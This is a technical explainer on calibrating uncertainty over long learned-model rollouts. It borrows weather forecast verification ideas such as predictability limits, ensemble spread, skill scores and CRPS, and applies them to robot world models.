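# Calibrating uncertainty over long model rollouts with weather forecast verification methods

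## Rollouts, ensembles and what calibration means

In a rollout, a model predicts the future one step at a time. Calibrating the uncertainty of a long rollout means making the uncertainty attached to a distant prediction agree with the errors that follow. Robots and other agents face this problem when they plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Weather forecasters faced it decades earlier. They run a model of the atmosphere forward in small time steps, and its output stops being useful after a week or two. They developed the discipline of forecast verification to measure how quickly that happens and whether a forecast's stated confidence is justified.

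### World models and rollouts

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what follows from an agent's state and actions. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), writes it as a probability distribution over the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), uses a wider definition that includes neural weather models such as GraphCast, which have no agent or actions. For a walking robot, the state might be a few dozen numbers giving the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, and the angle and speed of each joint. For a robot with a camera, it is more often a compressed internal code.

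Write x(t) for the state at step t, a(t) for the action and f for the model. A single prediction is x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t)). To look further ahead, the agent feeds the prediction back in, marked here with a hat:

x̂(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t))
x̂(t+2) = f(x̂(t+1), a(t+1))
x̂(t+3) = f(x̂(t+2), a(t+2)), and so on.

This is an autoregressive *rollout*. Only the top line uses a measured state. A prediction's *lead time* is how far ahead it reaches, measured in steps for an agent and in hours or days for weather.

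That is why accuracy at one step does not settle accuracy at step 100. Let F be the true dynamics, and suppose that after k steps the world is at x while the rollout is at x̂. The error one step later splits into two parts:

error(k+1) = [F(x, a) − f(x, a)] + [f(x, a) − f(x̂, a)]

The left bracket is the one-step error, which a developer measures by giving the model a true state and comparing its output with the next true state. The right bracket is the model's response to the error it has already accumulated. A one-step test does not measure this response, because it sets x̂ equal to x, which makes the right bracket zero.

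A model with a smaller one-step error can have a larger error after a long rollout. For example, suppose two models predict the same single quantity. Model A adds an error of 0.01 at every step and increases the existing error by 2%, while model B adds 0.02 and shrinks the existing error by 2%. After one step, A's error is half of B's, but after 100 steps A is off by 3.1 and B by 0.87. Error growth also depends on the physical system. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) found that in simple stable systems the error soon levels off instead of multiplying.

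Planning adds another risk. A planner searches for the action sequences that score best in the model, and some score well only because the model is wrong about them. The Shanghai team therefore treats compounding error as a problem for decisions as much as for prediction.

### Training on true states or on the model's own

Training partly determines how large the right-hand bracket grows. *Teacher forcing* gives a recurrent network the true previous state at every training step, regardless of what the network just predicted. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) credits the method to Williams and Zipser (1989) and shows that it amounts to training a one-step model.

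*Rollout training* scores the model on several steps of its own output. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, minimise an error averaged over N such steps (they add a similar term for contacts):

loss = (1/N) × the sum, for k = 1 to N, of αᵏ × error between x̂(t+k) and x(t+k)

where α is a factor that sets the weight of later steps. They treat teacher forcing as the special case N = 1. Their model of a four-legged robot reads 32 past steps and trains on 8 of its own, and they then train walking policies inside rollouts of a hundred steps. An older compromise comes from *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015): flip a coin at each training step to choose between the true previous item and the model's own, and shift the odds towards the model's own as training goes on.

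Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot's network with teacher forcing and with rollout training, then compared the errors on held-out recordings. Teacher forcing's error was 0.90 times rollout training's at one step, 1.5 times at 24 steps, 2.0 times at 100 and 5.0 times at 368. Anyone choosing by a one-step test would therefore pick the model with twice the error after two seconds of walking. Teacher forcing had the lower one-step error in only six of ten episodes, but the higher error at 368 steps in all ten. The recordings are simulated and cover one robot trotting on flat ground, so the ratios may not carry over to other machines, but one would expect the reversal from the two brackets, because teacher forcing never exposes the network to its own errors.

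Rollout training also has drawbacks. In weather models it lowers the error at long lead times but blurs the forecast, as *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) notes. When several futures remain possible, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, and averaging several possible storms doesn't produce a realistic storm. For robot video models, *RoboWorld* (2026) tested two methods that train on self-generated frames, using recordings of a robot pushing objects. Both produced plausible video, but it followed the commanded actions less closely, and neither method beat teacher forcing on a standard measure of image similarity.

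### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

A single rollout predicts one future but doesn't indicate how much to trust it. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts of the same future. Each forecast is a *member*, and the standard deviation across members is the *spread*. If 30 of 50 members predict more than a centimetre of rain tomorrow, the ensemble's raw probability of that much rain is 60%.

Weather services build an ensemble by running a model from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the observations, and by varying uncertain parts of its physics. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning usually build theirs by training several networks, or several output heads on one network, and starting them all from the same state. The spread across the mean predictions is called *disagreement*. Varying the starting state shows how sensitive the forecast is to small errors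 in that state, whereas disagreement reflects how much the training data left open about the dynamics. It can be low even when the predictions are wrong, because the networks can all make the same mistake.

Behind this lies a standard distinction. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, comes from randomness in the world. *Epistemic* uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, comes from the model's lack of knowledge. When each member predicts both a mean and a variance, a simple identity gives a rough split:

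total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the means, which is the square of the disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face better than chance. According to *JUCAL* (2026), extra measurements also shift the distinction. For example, an occasional foot slip is random in a model with no measure of friction, but becomes partly predictable when the model includes one.

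"Epistemic" is harder to define. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the usual definition, the part of uncertainty that shrinks with more data, fails in general. Its counterexample contains a binary unknown that survives any amount of the ordinary data but disappears after a single observation of a different kind, much as one push can show whether a door is locked when a year of video of the closed door cannot. Researchers also disagree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose only two models remain plausible and each is certain of the opposite outcome. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the dichotomy, observes that epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement, and close to zero if it means the number of models still plausible. For rollouts, it is prudent to treat disagreement as a signal that one can test against errors,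 and to leave open how much of the epistemic part it captures.

### Calibration, sharpness and ranking

Tests of an uncertainty signal should distinguish calibration, sharpness and ranking. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecasting method as *calibrated* if events to which it gives probability p occur with frequency p. *Sharpness* is how narrow the predicted distributions are, regardless of the outcome. *Ranking* is how well an uncertainty signal orders predictions from less to more wrong, regardless of the signal's scale.

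Suppose a robot predicts where five objects will come to rest. Its errors are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 cm, and its uncertainty signal reads 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 cm. The signal ranks the typical errors correctly, but every reading is ten times too small. About 68% of normally distributed errors lie within one standard deviation and only 8% within a tenth of one, so the signal's *coverage*, the fraction of outcomes inside the stated interval, is 8% instead of 68%.

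Whether this matters depends on the decision. It doesn't matter if a robot only has to choose the most predictable object, because the object with the smallest reading still has the smallest typical error. It does matter if the robot has to decide whether the third object will stop within 3 cm of the predicted spot. According to the signal, 3 cm is six standard deviations, so a miss is practically impossible. In fact, 3 cm is only 0.6 of a standard deviation, and the object stops outside that range more than half the time.

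If the signal instead read 6 cm for every object, coverage across the five would be 69%, almost exactly right, but the signal could not distinguish the 1 cm case from the 20 cm case. Similarly, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but gives no help in telling wet days from dry ones. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore set the goal as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. They add that calibration is a joint property of the predictions and the events that follow. Inspecting the model alone therefore cannot establish it.

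Multiplying the original five readings by ten would correct them, because the factor is the same for all five. In a rollout, the factor can change from step to step. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured the disagreement signal in the published version of the four-legged robot's model. At 100 steps, the signal's rank correlation with the actual error was +0.90, where +1 is a perfect ordering, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one spread of the prediction. The factor needed to restore 68% coverage was nearly five times as large at step 100 as at step one, so no single multiplier would correct both.

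### Verification and the two reference forecasts

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing saved forecasts with their outcomes, usually one lead time at a time. The JWGFVR guide *Forecast verification*, written by an international working group of meteorologists, describes its methods as easy to apply in other fields. *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robotics. Its system logs how often a robot's predictions have come true under similar conditions and at similar lead times, and the paper cites meteorology's long records of past forecasts as the precedent.

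An error figure is hard to interpret by itself, because some outcomes are easy to predict. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, therefore separates accuracy, the agreement between forecast and observation, from skill, which is accuracy relative to an unskilled *reference forecast*. The two standard references are *persistence*, which assumes that the latest observation will continue unchanged, and *climatology*, which forecasts the long-run average, normally for the place and time of year.

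Persistence is the stronger baseline at short lead times, and climatology is stronger at long ones. If a quantity fluctuates around a fixed average with constant variance σ², and r is the correlation between values one lead time apart, then persistence has a mean squared error of 2σ²(1 − r) and climatology has a mean squared error of σ². Persistence therefore has the lower error when r is above one half. When r falls to zero, its mean squared error is twice that of climatology.

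*Too Rare to Learn* (2026), a study of a neural model of the Bay of Bengal, reports one-day-ahead errors of 0.0242 for persistence and 0.0929 for climatology, on a standardised scale. The best blend of the two kept 97% of the previous day's departure from the average and improved on persistence alone by only about 1%.

According to *VistaCast* (2026), the neural weather models Pangu-Weather and GraphCast are accurate in the first week, but their rollouts diverge rapidly beyond two weeks, and their errors soon exceed those of climatology, a forecast based on historical averages.

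An agent can easily compute equivalents of both. Holding the last measured state corresponds to persistence, and predicting the average of the training data corresponds to climatology. Singh uses both as minimum baselines but doesn't give them the meteorological names, so the correspondence is an analogy. In Singh's audit, the teacher-forced model became less accurate than the held state at step 29, a little over half a second into the rollout. For a moving robot, "no change" can mean that it stays where it is or that it keeps its present velocity, and over a short walk constant velocity is much harder to beat.

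### When to stop relying on a rollout

An agent must decide when to stop relying on a rollout before it sees the outcome, and the right lead time depends on what the agent needs. The *skill horizon* is the lead time at which a forecast stops beating its reference forecast. The *trust horizon* is the lead time up to which the error stays below a chosen tolerance, at a chosen confidence if one is stated. The two can differ widely. For example, a rollout may still beat persistence at two seconds with an error of ten centimetres, which is small enough for crossing a room but much too large for placing a foot on a stair.

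Two kinds of evidence can help predict a rollout's error. A record of past rollouts gives the typical error at each lead time, but this average may not fit the current case, for example if today's floor is wetter than most. A signal from the current rollout, such as ensemble spread, can reflect today's conditions, but its scale is meaningless until someone has checked it against outcomes. Weather services do this using their records of past forecasts.

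Unlike a weather service, an agent chooses the actions its predictions depend on, so it can check predictions only for the plans it carries out. It also has far fewer verified cases. The recordings behind Singh's measurements yield only 20 non-overlapping long trajectories, while a weather service can check new forecasts every day at every station it runs.

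## Theory of how forecast errors grow with lead time

How long an agent can rely on a rollout depends on how fast the rollout's error grows. The starting state is slightly wrong, and the model adds a little more error at every step. The dynamics then amplify these errors, leave them unchanged or damp them. Meteorologists studied errors in the starting state first, and concluded that their growth limits useful weather forecasts to about two weeks.

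### Lorenz and the two-week limit

In 1963 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a model of convection with three variables and no randomness. Two runs from almost identical states soon had nothing in common. While the difference between two such runs is small, it grows roughly as

difference(t) ≈ difference(0) × exp(λt)

Here λ is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, the long-run average rate at which a tiny difference grows. A system with n variables has n exponents, one for each independent direction an error can take, but the largest soon dominates the error's growth. If the system's state stays within bounds, a positive λ usually means the system is chaotic. In Lorenz's model λ is about 0.906 per unit of model time, so a small error doubles every 0.77 units.

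Exponential growth eventually stops, because two states of the atmosphere can differ only so much. The error *saturates* when the forecast resembles the outcome no more than a random weather map from the same season would. At that point a single forecast is no better than persistence at long lead times: its mean squared error is 2σ², twice that of climatology, where σ² is the variance of the forecast quantity. In a 1982 study of forecasts from ECMWF, the European weather centre, Lorenz described both phases with one equation:

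dE/dt = aE × (1 − E/S)

where E is the error, a is the growth rate of small errors and S is the saturation level. With a doubling time of two days, an error that starts at 1% of S reaches half of S after about 13 days. Halving the starting error adds two days, and halving it again adds another two.

Taken alone, this equation allows forecasts of any length, provided that the starting state is accurate enough. Lorenz had already argued in 1969 that the atmosphere does not. He used a simplified model of turbulence in which errors in small eddies spread to larger ones. Small eddies also turn over faster: where the energy follows the −5/3 power law common in turbulence, an eddy of half the size turns over in 0.63 of the time. Suppose that an error takes one turnover time to spread from each size of eddy to the next, and that the last and slowest of these stages takes a time T. An error that starts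 in infinitely small eddies then reaches the largest after

T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7T

The sum is finite, so measuring smaller and smaller eddies extends the forecast by less and less time. Many meteorologists use *butterfly effect* only for this finite limit, which Lorenz's three-variable model of 1963 does not have.

The two-week figure predates the 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to Charney and colleagues (1966), who reported that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. They add that Lorenz's turbulence model left out processes that matter for the real limit, as Lorenz later acknowledged. More complete models still give limits of the same order. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, cite estimates of about 15 days for the intrinsic limit in mid-latitudes and about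 10 days for what forecasts achieve in practice. Better models would close roughly half of this five-day gap, and better starting states the other half. Other simulations put the limit at 17 days in mid-latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. The estimates vary partly because each study chooses how large an error counts as the end of predictability.

### Forecasting a distribution

Because small errors grow this fast, Edward Epstein proposed in 1969 that meteorologists forecast the probability distribution of the atmosphere's state. His method, *stochastic dynamic prediction*, steps the mean of every variable forward in time, along with all the variances and covariances. This takes a lot of computation because n variables have n(n+1)/2 variances and covariances, which is 6 for Lorenz's three-variable model and about 500 billion for a model with a million variables.

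In 1974, Cecil Leith analysed an approximation that needs less computation. It draws a few starting states at random from the range that the observations allow and runs the model from each. The average of these runs, or members, is a better forecast than any one of them. Once m members and the outcome are all independent, the mean squared error of the average is σ²(1 + 1/m). That is 2σ² for one member, 1.125σ² for eight and σ², the same as climatology, for very many. Leith judged eight members enough for a good average, although estimating the spread takes more. Weather centres developed ensemble systems in the 1990s, which typically have 10 to 100 members, according to Rasp and colleagues.

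### An error budget for a rollout

A robot often measures its own state well and predicts with a rough model, so the errors that the model adds can matter more than the starting error. The previous section split a rollout's error into a new one-step error and the model's response to the existing error. Suppose that the new error is at most d at every step, and that each step multiplies the existing error by exp(λ). Starting from an exact state, the error is at most

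Err(1) = d
Err(2) = d + d × exp(λ)
Err(3) = d + d × exp(λ) + d × exp(2λ)

and after H steps

Err(H) = d × the sum, for t = 0 to H − 1, of exp(λt)

The term for t = 0 is the newest error, which has had no time to grow, and the last term is the oldest. Weather researchers have divided error the same way. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) cites studies, including one by Dalcher and Kalnay (1987), in which the starting error grows while the model keeps adding more.

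With a tolerance of 0.5, the budget gives these trust horizons:

| Growth rate λ per step | How the error grows | Horizon for d = 0.01 | Horizon for d = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | exponentially | 18 steps | 24 steps |
| 0 | linearly | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| −0.1 | levels off | no limit | no limit |

In the bottom row, the error for d = 0.01 levels off at about 0.105, well below the tolerance. In the top row, halving the one-step error extends the 18-step horizon by only six steps. To double the horizon to 36 steps, a developer would have to cut the one-step error to about 0.0015, roughly a seventh of its original size. Halving λ to 0.05 instead would extend the horizon to 25 steps. Halving the one-step error therefore doubles the horizon when errors only add up, but extends it much less when the dynamics amplify them.

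The budget is a worst case because it assumes all errors have the same sign. If the one-step errors were random and independent with standard deviation d, they would partly cancel. At λ = 0, the typical error would then grow as d√H and take 2,500 steps instead of 50 to reach 0.5. The budget also leaves out saturation, so it fails once the error is comparable to the natural range of the quantity.

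### Reading the growth rate off a learned model

In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) tries to compute a trust horizon from the learned model alone, before comparing any rollout with reality. The central theorem contains the same sum as the budget, so it has the same three regimes. When λ is positive, the horizon for a tolerance ε is roughly log(1/ε)/λ. When λ is zero, the error grows linearly, and when λ is negative, it levels off above zero.

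However, the theorem covers a narrower quantity than the budget. It concerns symmetries, such as rotating the table on which a robot works. A model is *equivariant* if rotating its input rotates its prediction in the same way. The theorem limits how much a nearly equivariant model's error can change under such a rotation, but the total error can still be large in every orientation.

Wang computes λ from the model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the current state affects the next one. For Lorenz's 1963 system, λ computed from a learned model was within 1 to 8% of the true value. A close match was much harder to get on a 40-variable version of Lorenz-96, a standard test system in which variables arranged in a ring influence their neighbours. Wang trained two networks on the same data. One treated every position on the ring alike, as the true system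 does, and the other was a dense network without that constraint. Their forecasts were about equally accurate, but the dense network's λ was typically about 3.4 times too large. This can happen because accurate predictions constrain a network's outputs much more tightly than its derivatives, and λ depends on the derivatives.

Wang then tested whether the wrong λ matters for a decision. An agent forecast the 40 variables and could observe the true state only a limited number of times. The constrained network made the forecasts in both arms of the test, which differed only in which network's λ set the interval between observations. With the constrained network's λ, the forecast error exceeded the tolerance on a median of 10% of steps. With the dense network's λ, the median was 63%, and this λ performed worse in all 20 repetitions.

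Overestimating the growth rate λ wasted observations here, although it seems cautious. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a forecast stays within tolerance for 50 steps, and the agent can observe 19 times. Observing every 50 steps covers the whole episode. An agent that overestimates λ by a factor of 3.4 observes about every 15 steps and uses its last observation near step 280. Its forecast leaves the tolerance 50 steps later and stays outside it for the remaining 67% of the episode.

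The result does not show that a symmetric network is necessary for scheduling observations well. When Wang rescaled the dense network's horizon to match measured errors, the median gap between the two networks over ten repetitions fell from 52 percentage points to 6. Disagreement within a four-model ensemble and a conformal estimate from ten rollouts also predicted the horizon slightly better than the constrained network's λ. However, the λ method needs neither extra training nor calibration data.

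### The audit of published world models

Robots' world models rarely have exact symmetries, so Wang also applied the method to 84 published TD-MPC2 models for simulated control tasks such as walking and balancing. TD-MPC2 is a reinforcement learning agent that plans using a compressed internal representation. For each model, Wang computed λ for rollouts under the agent's own policy and compared the predicted horizon with the step at which the relative error passed 20%.

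The method gave no horizon for half of the models, 42 in all, because λ was not reliably positive. For 13 of them this was reasonable, since at least half of the rollouts never passed the threshold. For the other 29, the predictions still went wrong because of bias. A negative λ in a learned code therefore does not guarantee accuracy, because a latent rollout can contract onto familiar states while the real robot does something else.

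The measured horizon was between two thirds and one and a half times the predicted one in only 11 of the 42 models with a horizon. In 25 models, the typical rollout passed the threshold within three steps, so the one-step error took up most of the tolerance before growth could have much effect. In the 15 models where the typical rollout lasted at least five steps, the median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 0.94, and eight of the measured horizons were within the range above. Wang made this split after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. The pattern agrees with the budget, in which λ determines the horizon only if d is small compared with the tolerance.

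Larger models did not give steadily better horizons. For one walking task, Wang audited multitask versions of TD-MPC2 with 1 million to 317 million parameters. λ was negative for the models with 1 million and 48 million parameters. It was positive for those with 5, 19 and 317 million, and their ratios of measured to predicted horizon were 0.39, 1.91 and 1.22, respectively. Wang had only one trained model of each size and measured the horizons on a single episode. When Wang repeated the measurement on other episodes for smaller single-task models, the ratio for one of them ranged from 0.16 to 0.94. These data can rule out a strong, steady gain from size in this set of models, but not a weak one.

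The best planning depth can be shorter than the predicted horizon, even when that horizon is accurate. On Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-link pendulum, the predicted horizon was 82 steps, but plans half as long (41 steps) earned the highest return. The agent never succeeded with plans of 164 steps or more. The predicted horizon was therefore the depth beyond which planning was useless.

### Do learned weather models reproduce error growth?

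Errors may grow at a different rate in a learned model than in the real system. Weather is a demanding test because detailed physics-based models provide a reference. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran six AI weather models from five starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. They measured the spread as the variance of the wind across the five runs and compared it with the spread in ICON, a German physics-based model.

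In the finest-resolution version of ICON, the variance grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, starting in areas of heavy rain. After two days it was doubling about once a day. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, two of the AI models, lacked the rapid first phase. Each tenfold reduction in the starting differences lengthened their predictability by the same amount. If these models were right, the atmosphere's predictability would have no limit. In coarser versions of ICON, predictability levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

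GraphCast and some of the other AI models did show fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise unrelated to rainfall. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on a CPU instead of a GPU. GraphCast's error growth implied a predictability limit of about 15 days on one processor and 17 on the other. A plausible predictability limit is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right error growth.

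The fault may matter little for everyday forecasting, because real starting errors are about a thousand times larger than those in the test, and errors of that size grow at similar rates in all the models. By analogy, a robot's learned model might reproduce the growth of large errors but not of small ones. An ensemble started from very similar states would then have too little spread.

Models built to produce ensembles have a related weakness. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, with 50 members each, from one starting date. In all four, the peak of the spread moved to larger scales over five days, as theory predicts. But at smaller scales, with wavelengths of about 400 km, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the reference ensemble's variance and did not catch up. The other three began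 close to saturation at that scale, so this comparison is a weak test of whether they can amplify a tiny error.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, propose that errors grow slowly because the training data omit the small, fast processes through which errors grow. They tested this on a version of Lorenz-96 with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network that saw only the slow variables at long intervals had an error growth rate λ about eight times smaller than the true system's. A network that saw all the variables at short intervals reproduced the true λ fairly well, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's. Slow error growth can thus improve forecasts, because the network learns the average effect of the fast variables without inheriting their errors.

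They found the same trade-off in the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which have time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With shorter steps, early error growth became more like ICON's, but the lead time with useful skill fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of that fall may come from accumulated one-step errors, since the 1-hour model takes 24 steps to cover a day and the 24-hour model takes one.

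### Testing the limit with learned models

Vonich and Hakim (2025) used the AI weather model GraphCast to question the two-week limit. For 732 start times in 2020, they worked backwards through the network from the forecast error to the starting state, then adjusted that state to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. The adjusted states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set optimised over 32 days, the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days.

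This is a hindcast, since the method needs the future weather to find the right starting state. It shows that some starting states lead GraphCast to accurate month-long forecasts. It doesn't establish that the real atmosphere is predictable for that long, because an adjusted state can also compensate for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, on day four. GraphCast's coarse grid also leaves out the small scales where the butterfly effect begins. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on predictability, and the evidence from error growth supports this view.

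The later study by Vonich and Hakim shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of error. Adjusting GraphCast's weights alone improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state alone, and so did many mixtures of the two. Vonich and Hakim made progress by testing changes to the starting state on a second model, Pangu-Weather. When they accepted only changes that also improved its forecast, the gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. A change that helps two different models is more likely to be a real correction to the state.

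### What a growth rate leaves out

The budget uses one λ for every step, but real growth rates vary with the state. A walking robot's errors may shrink while a foot is on the ground and jump when the next foot lands. The total growth over a short rollout is the product of the growth factors at the states it passes through, which can differ greatly from the growth calculated with the long-run average λ. In one of Wang's tests on Lorenz's 1963 system, an early stretch gave a λ of about 3.7, four times the long-run value. For a simulated hopping robot, λ ranged from −0.13 to +0.07 depending on the starting state, so even its sign was uncertain.

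A constant bias is harder to detect, because λ measures how two rollouts of the same model move apart. If the model adds the same error b at every step, subtracting one rollout from the other cancels b. For example, suppose a model places a robot one centimetre too far forward at each step and does not amplify errors. After 50 steps the prediction is half a metre off, but two rollouts that started a millimetre apart are still a millimetre apart.

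Wang's audit includes V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta with an image encoder of about a billion parameters. Its λ of roughly 0.18 per step implied a horizon of about nine steps at a tolerance of 0.2. On 40 recorded episodes from real robots, however, the median error was already 0.63 after one step, and it then grew five to six times more slowly than λ implied. The model still had skill at one step, since persistence had an error of 0.74, but it had no trust horizon at that tolerance.

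## Scores and diagnostics used to verify ensemble forecasts

Comparing saved forecasts with their outcomes can reveal a constant bias, which a growth rate computed from a model cannot. Meteorologists use scores, which reduce the comparison to one number and so can rank competing forecasts, and diagnostics such as histograms, which help show what is wrong with a forecast. Each of these tools misses some kinds of fault, so forecasters use several together.

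### Why the error is not enough

For a given outcome, the error of the ensemble mean depends only on where the ensemble is centred, not on how widely its members are spread. Suppose five members predict tomorrow's temperature as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 °C, and it turns out to be 6 °C. The ensemble mean is 3 °C, so its error is 3 °C. Members of −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 °C would have given the same error, although their range includes 6 °C and the first ensemble's does not.

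Averaging the errors of the individual members wrongly favors narrow ensembles. The average is 3 °C for the narrow ensemble and 3.4 °C for the wide one, and in the long run it is lowest when all members give the same value. Scoring probabilities by their distance from the outcome causes the same problem. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and the penalty is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). A forecaster who states 70% has an average penalty of 0.42, while one who falsely claims to be certain of rain averages only 0.30.

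Squaring the difference removes the advantage of false certainty. The average penalty is then 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. A scoring rule with this property is *proper*. Let S(F, y) be the penalty for issuing the distribution F when the outcome is y. If outcomes really follow the distribution G, a proper score satisfies

expected S(G, y) ≤ expected S(F, y), for every F

so no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. The score is *strictly proper* if only the true distribution reaches the minimum. As Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) explain in *Verification*, a proper score gives a forecaster no reason to state anything but an honest belief. The squared error of the ensemble mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean reaches the minimum.

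### Brier score and reliability diagram

The squared penalty for a yes-or-no event is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Rare events make the score hard to read. If a robot falls on 1% of its walks, a forecast that it never falls scores 0.01, which looks excellent but carries no information.

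A *reliability diagram* tests calibration directly by grouping forecasts by stated probability and plotting how often the event happened in each group. Meteorologists often call calibration *reliability*, as *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) does. A reliable forecast's points lie on the diagonal. If events forecast at 90% happen 60% of the time and events forecast at 10% happen 30% of the time, the forecasts are overconfident. Groups with few cases can fall far from the diagonal by chance. The diagram also gives little information about usefulness, since forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day, as in the earlier example, produces a single point exactly on the diagonal.

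The Brier score takes both into account. Gneiting and colleagues note that it has a calibration component and a refinement component, and a common way of writing the split is

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + f(1 − f)

Here f is the overall frequency of the event. Miscalibration is the average squared distance of the groups from the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared difference between each group's event frequency and f. Both are zero if every forecast gives f as the probability.

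### Skill score and anomaly correlation

A *skill score* compares a forecast's score with that of a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − S / S_ref

where S and S_ref are averages over the same cases and a perfect score is zero. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse. In the example of the falling robot, always announcing 1% scores 0.0099, so the forecast that it never falls has a skill of −0.01.

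The meaning of a skill score depends on the reference forecast. *Kastor* (Couairon, Jacq and colleagues, 2026) tests learned simulators of fluids and other physical systems, using a model trained with an earlier method as the reference. A positive skill score therefore shows an improvement on that method, but not that either model beats climatology. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen note that a skill score can be improper even when it is computed from a proper score.

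Averaging can also hide faults. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) averages skill over several variables, which is possible because skill has no unit, but a good average can hide a variable that has lost all its skill. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes a learned model for forecasts several weeks ahead, uses a skill score for bias. It averages the signed errors at each place and lead time, takes the absolute value of each average, and then averages over the map, so a region that is too warm can't cancel one that is too cold.

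The *anomaly correlation* compares patterns. Let f′ and o′ be the departures of forecast and observation from climatology. Then

anomaly correlation = Σ f′o′ / √(Σ f′² × Σ o′²)

with the sums taken over places, cases or both. A value of 1 means that the departures have the same pattern, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If the forecast departures have the right variance, the earlier formula for the error of persistence applies, with r as the anomaly correlation. A single forecast therefore stops beating climatology when r falls to 0.5, and meteorologists often treat 0.6 as the limit of usefulness.

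Multiplying every forecast departure from climatology by ten leaves the anomaly correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted departures are the right size. If the climatology is a year-round average, a forecast can also get a high correlation just by being warm in summer and cold in winter.

### CRPS and its fair version

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, extends the Brier score from events to quantities. For any threshold z, an ensemble gives a probability that the outcome will be at most z, namely the fraction of members at or below z. The CRPS adds up the Brier penalties over all thresholds:

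CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

where F(z) is that fraction, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. With members at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 °C and an outcome of 6 °C, F rises by 0.2 at each member, and each one-degree interval from 1 to 6 °C contributes one term:

CRPS = 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.8² + 1² = 2.2 °C

An equivalent formula makes the role of spread easier to see:

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

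The first average measures the members' error. The second measures their spread over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. The example gives 3 − ½ × 1.6 = 2.2 °C. The wider ensemble of −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 °C scores better, at 3.4 − ½ × 3.2 = 1.8 °C, because the error rises by 0.4 °C but the subtracted spread term rises by 0.8 °C. A single forecast of 3 °C has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error of 3 °C. The CRPS can therefore compare a single rollout with an ensemble, in the same units as the forecast quantity.

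The second average in the CRPS, the mean absolute difference between members, is too small in a small ensemble because it includes the zeros from pairing each member with itself. The *fair* CRPS leaves these pairs out by dividing by M(M − 1) instead of M², where M is the number of members. In the example, this raises the second average from 1.6 to 2, so the fair CRPS is 3 − ½ × 2 = 2.0.

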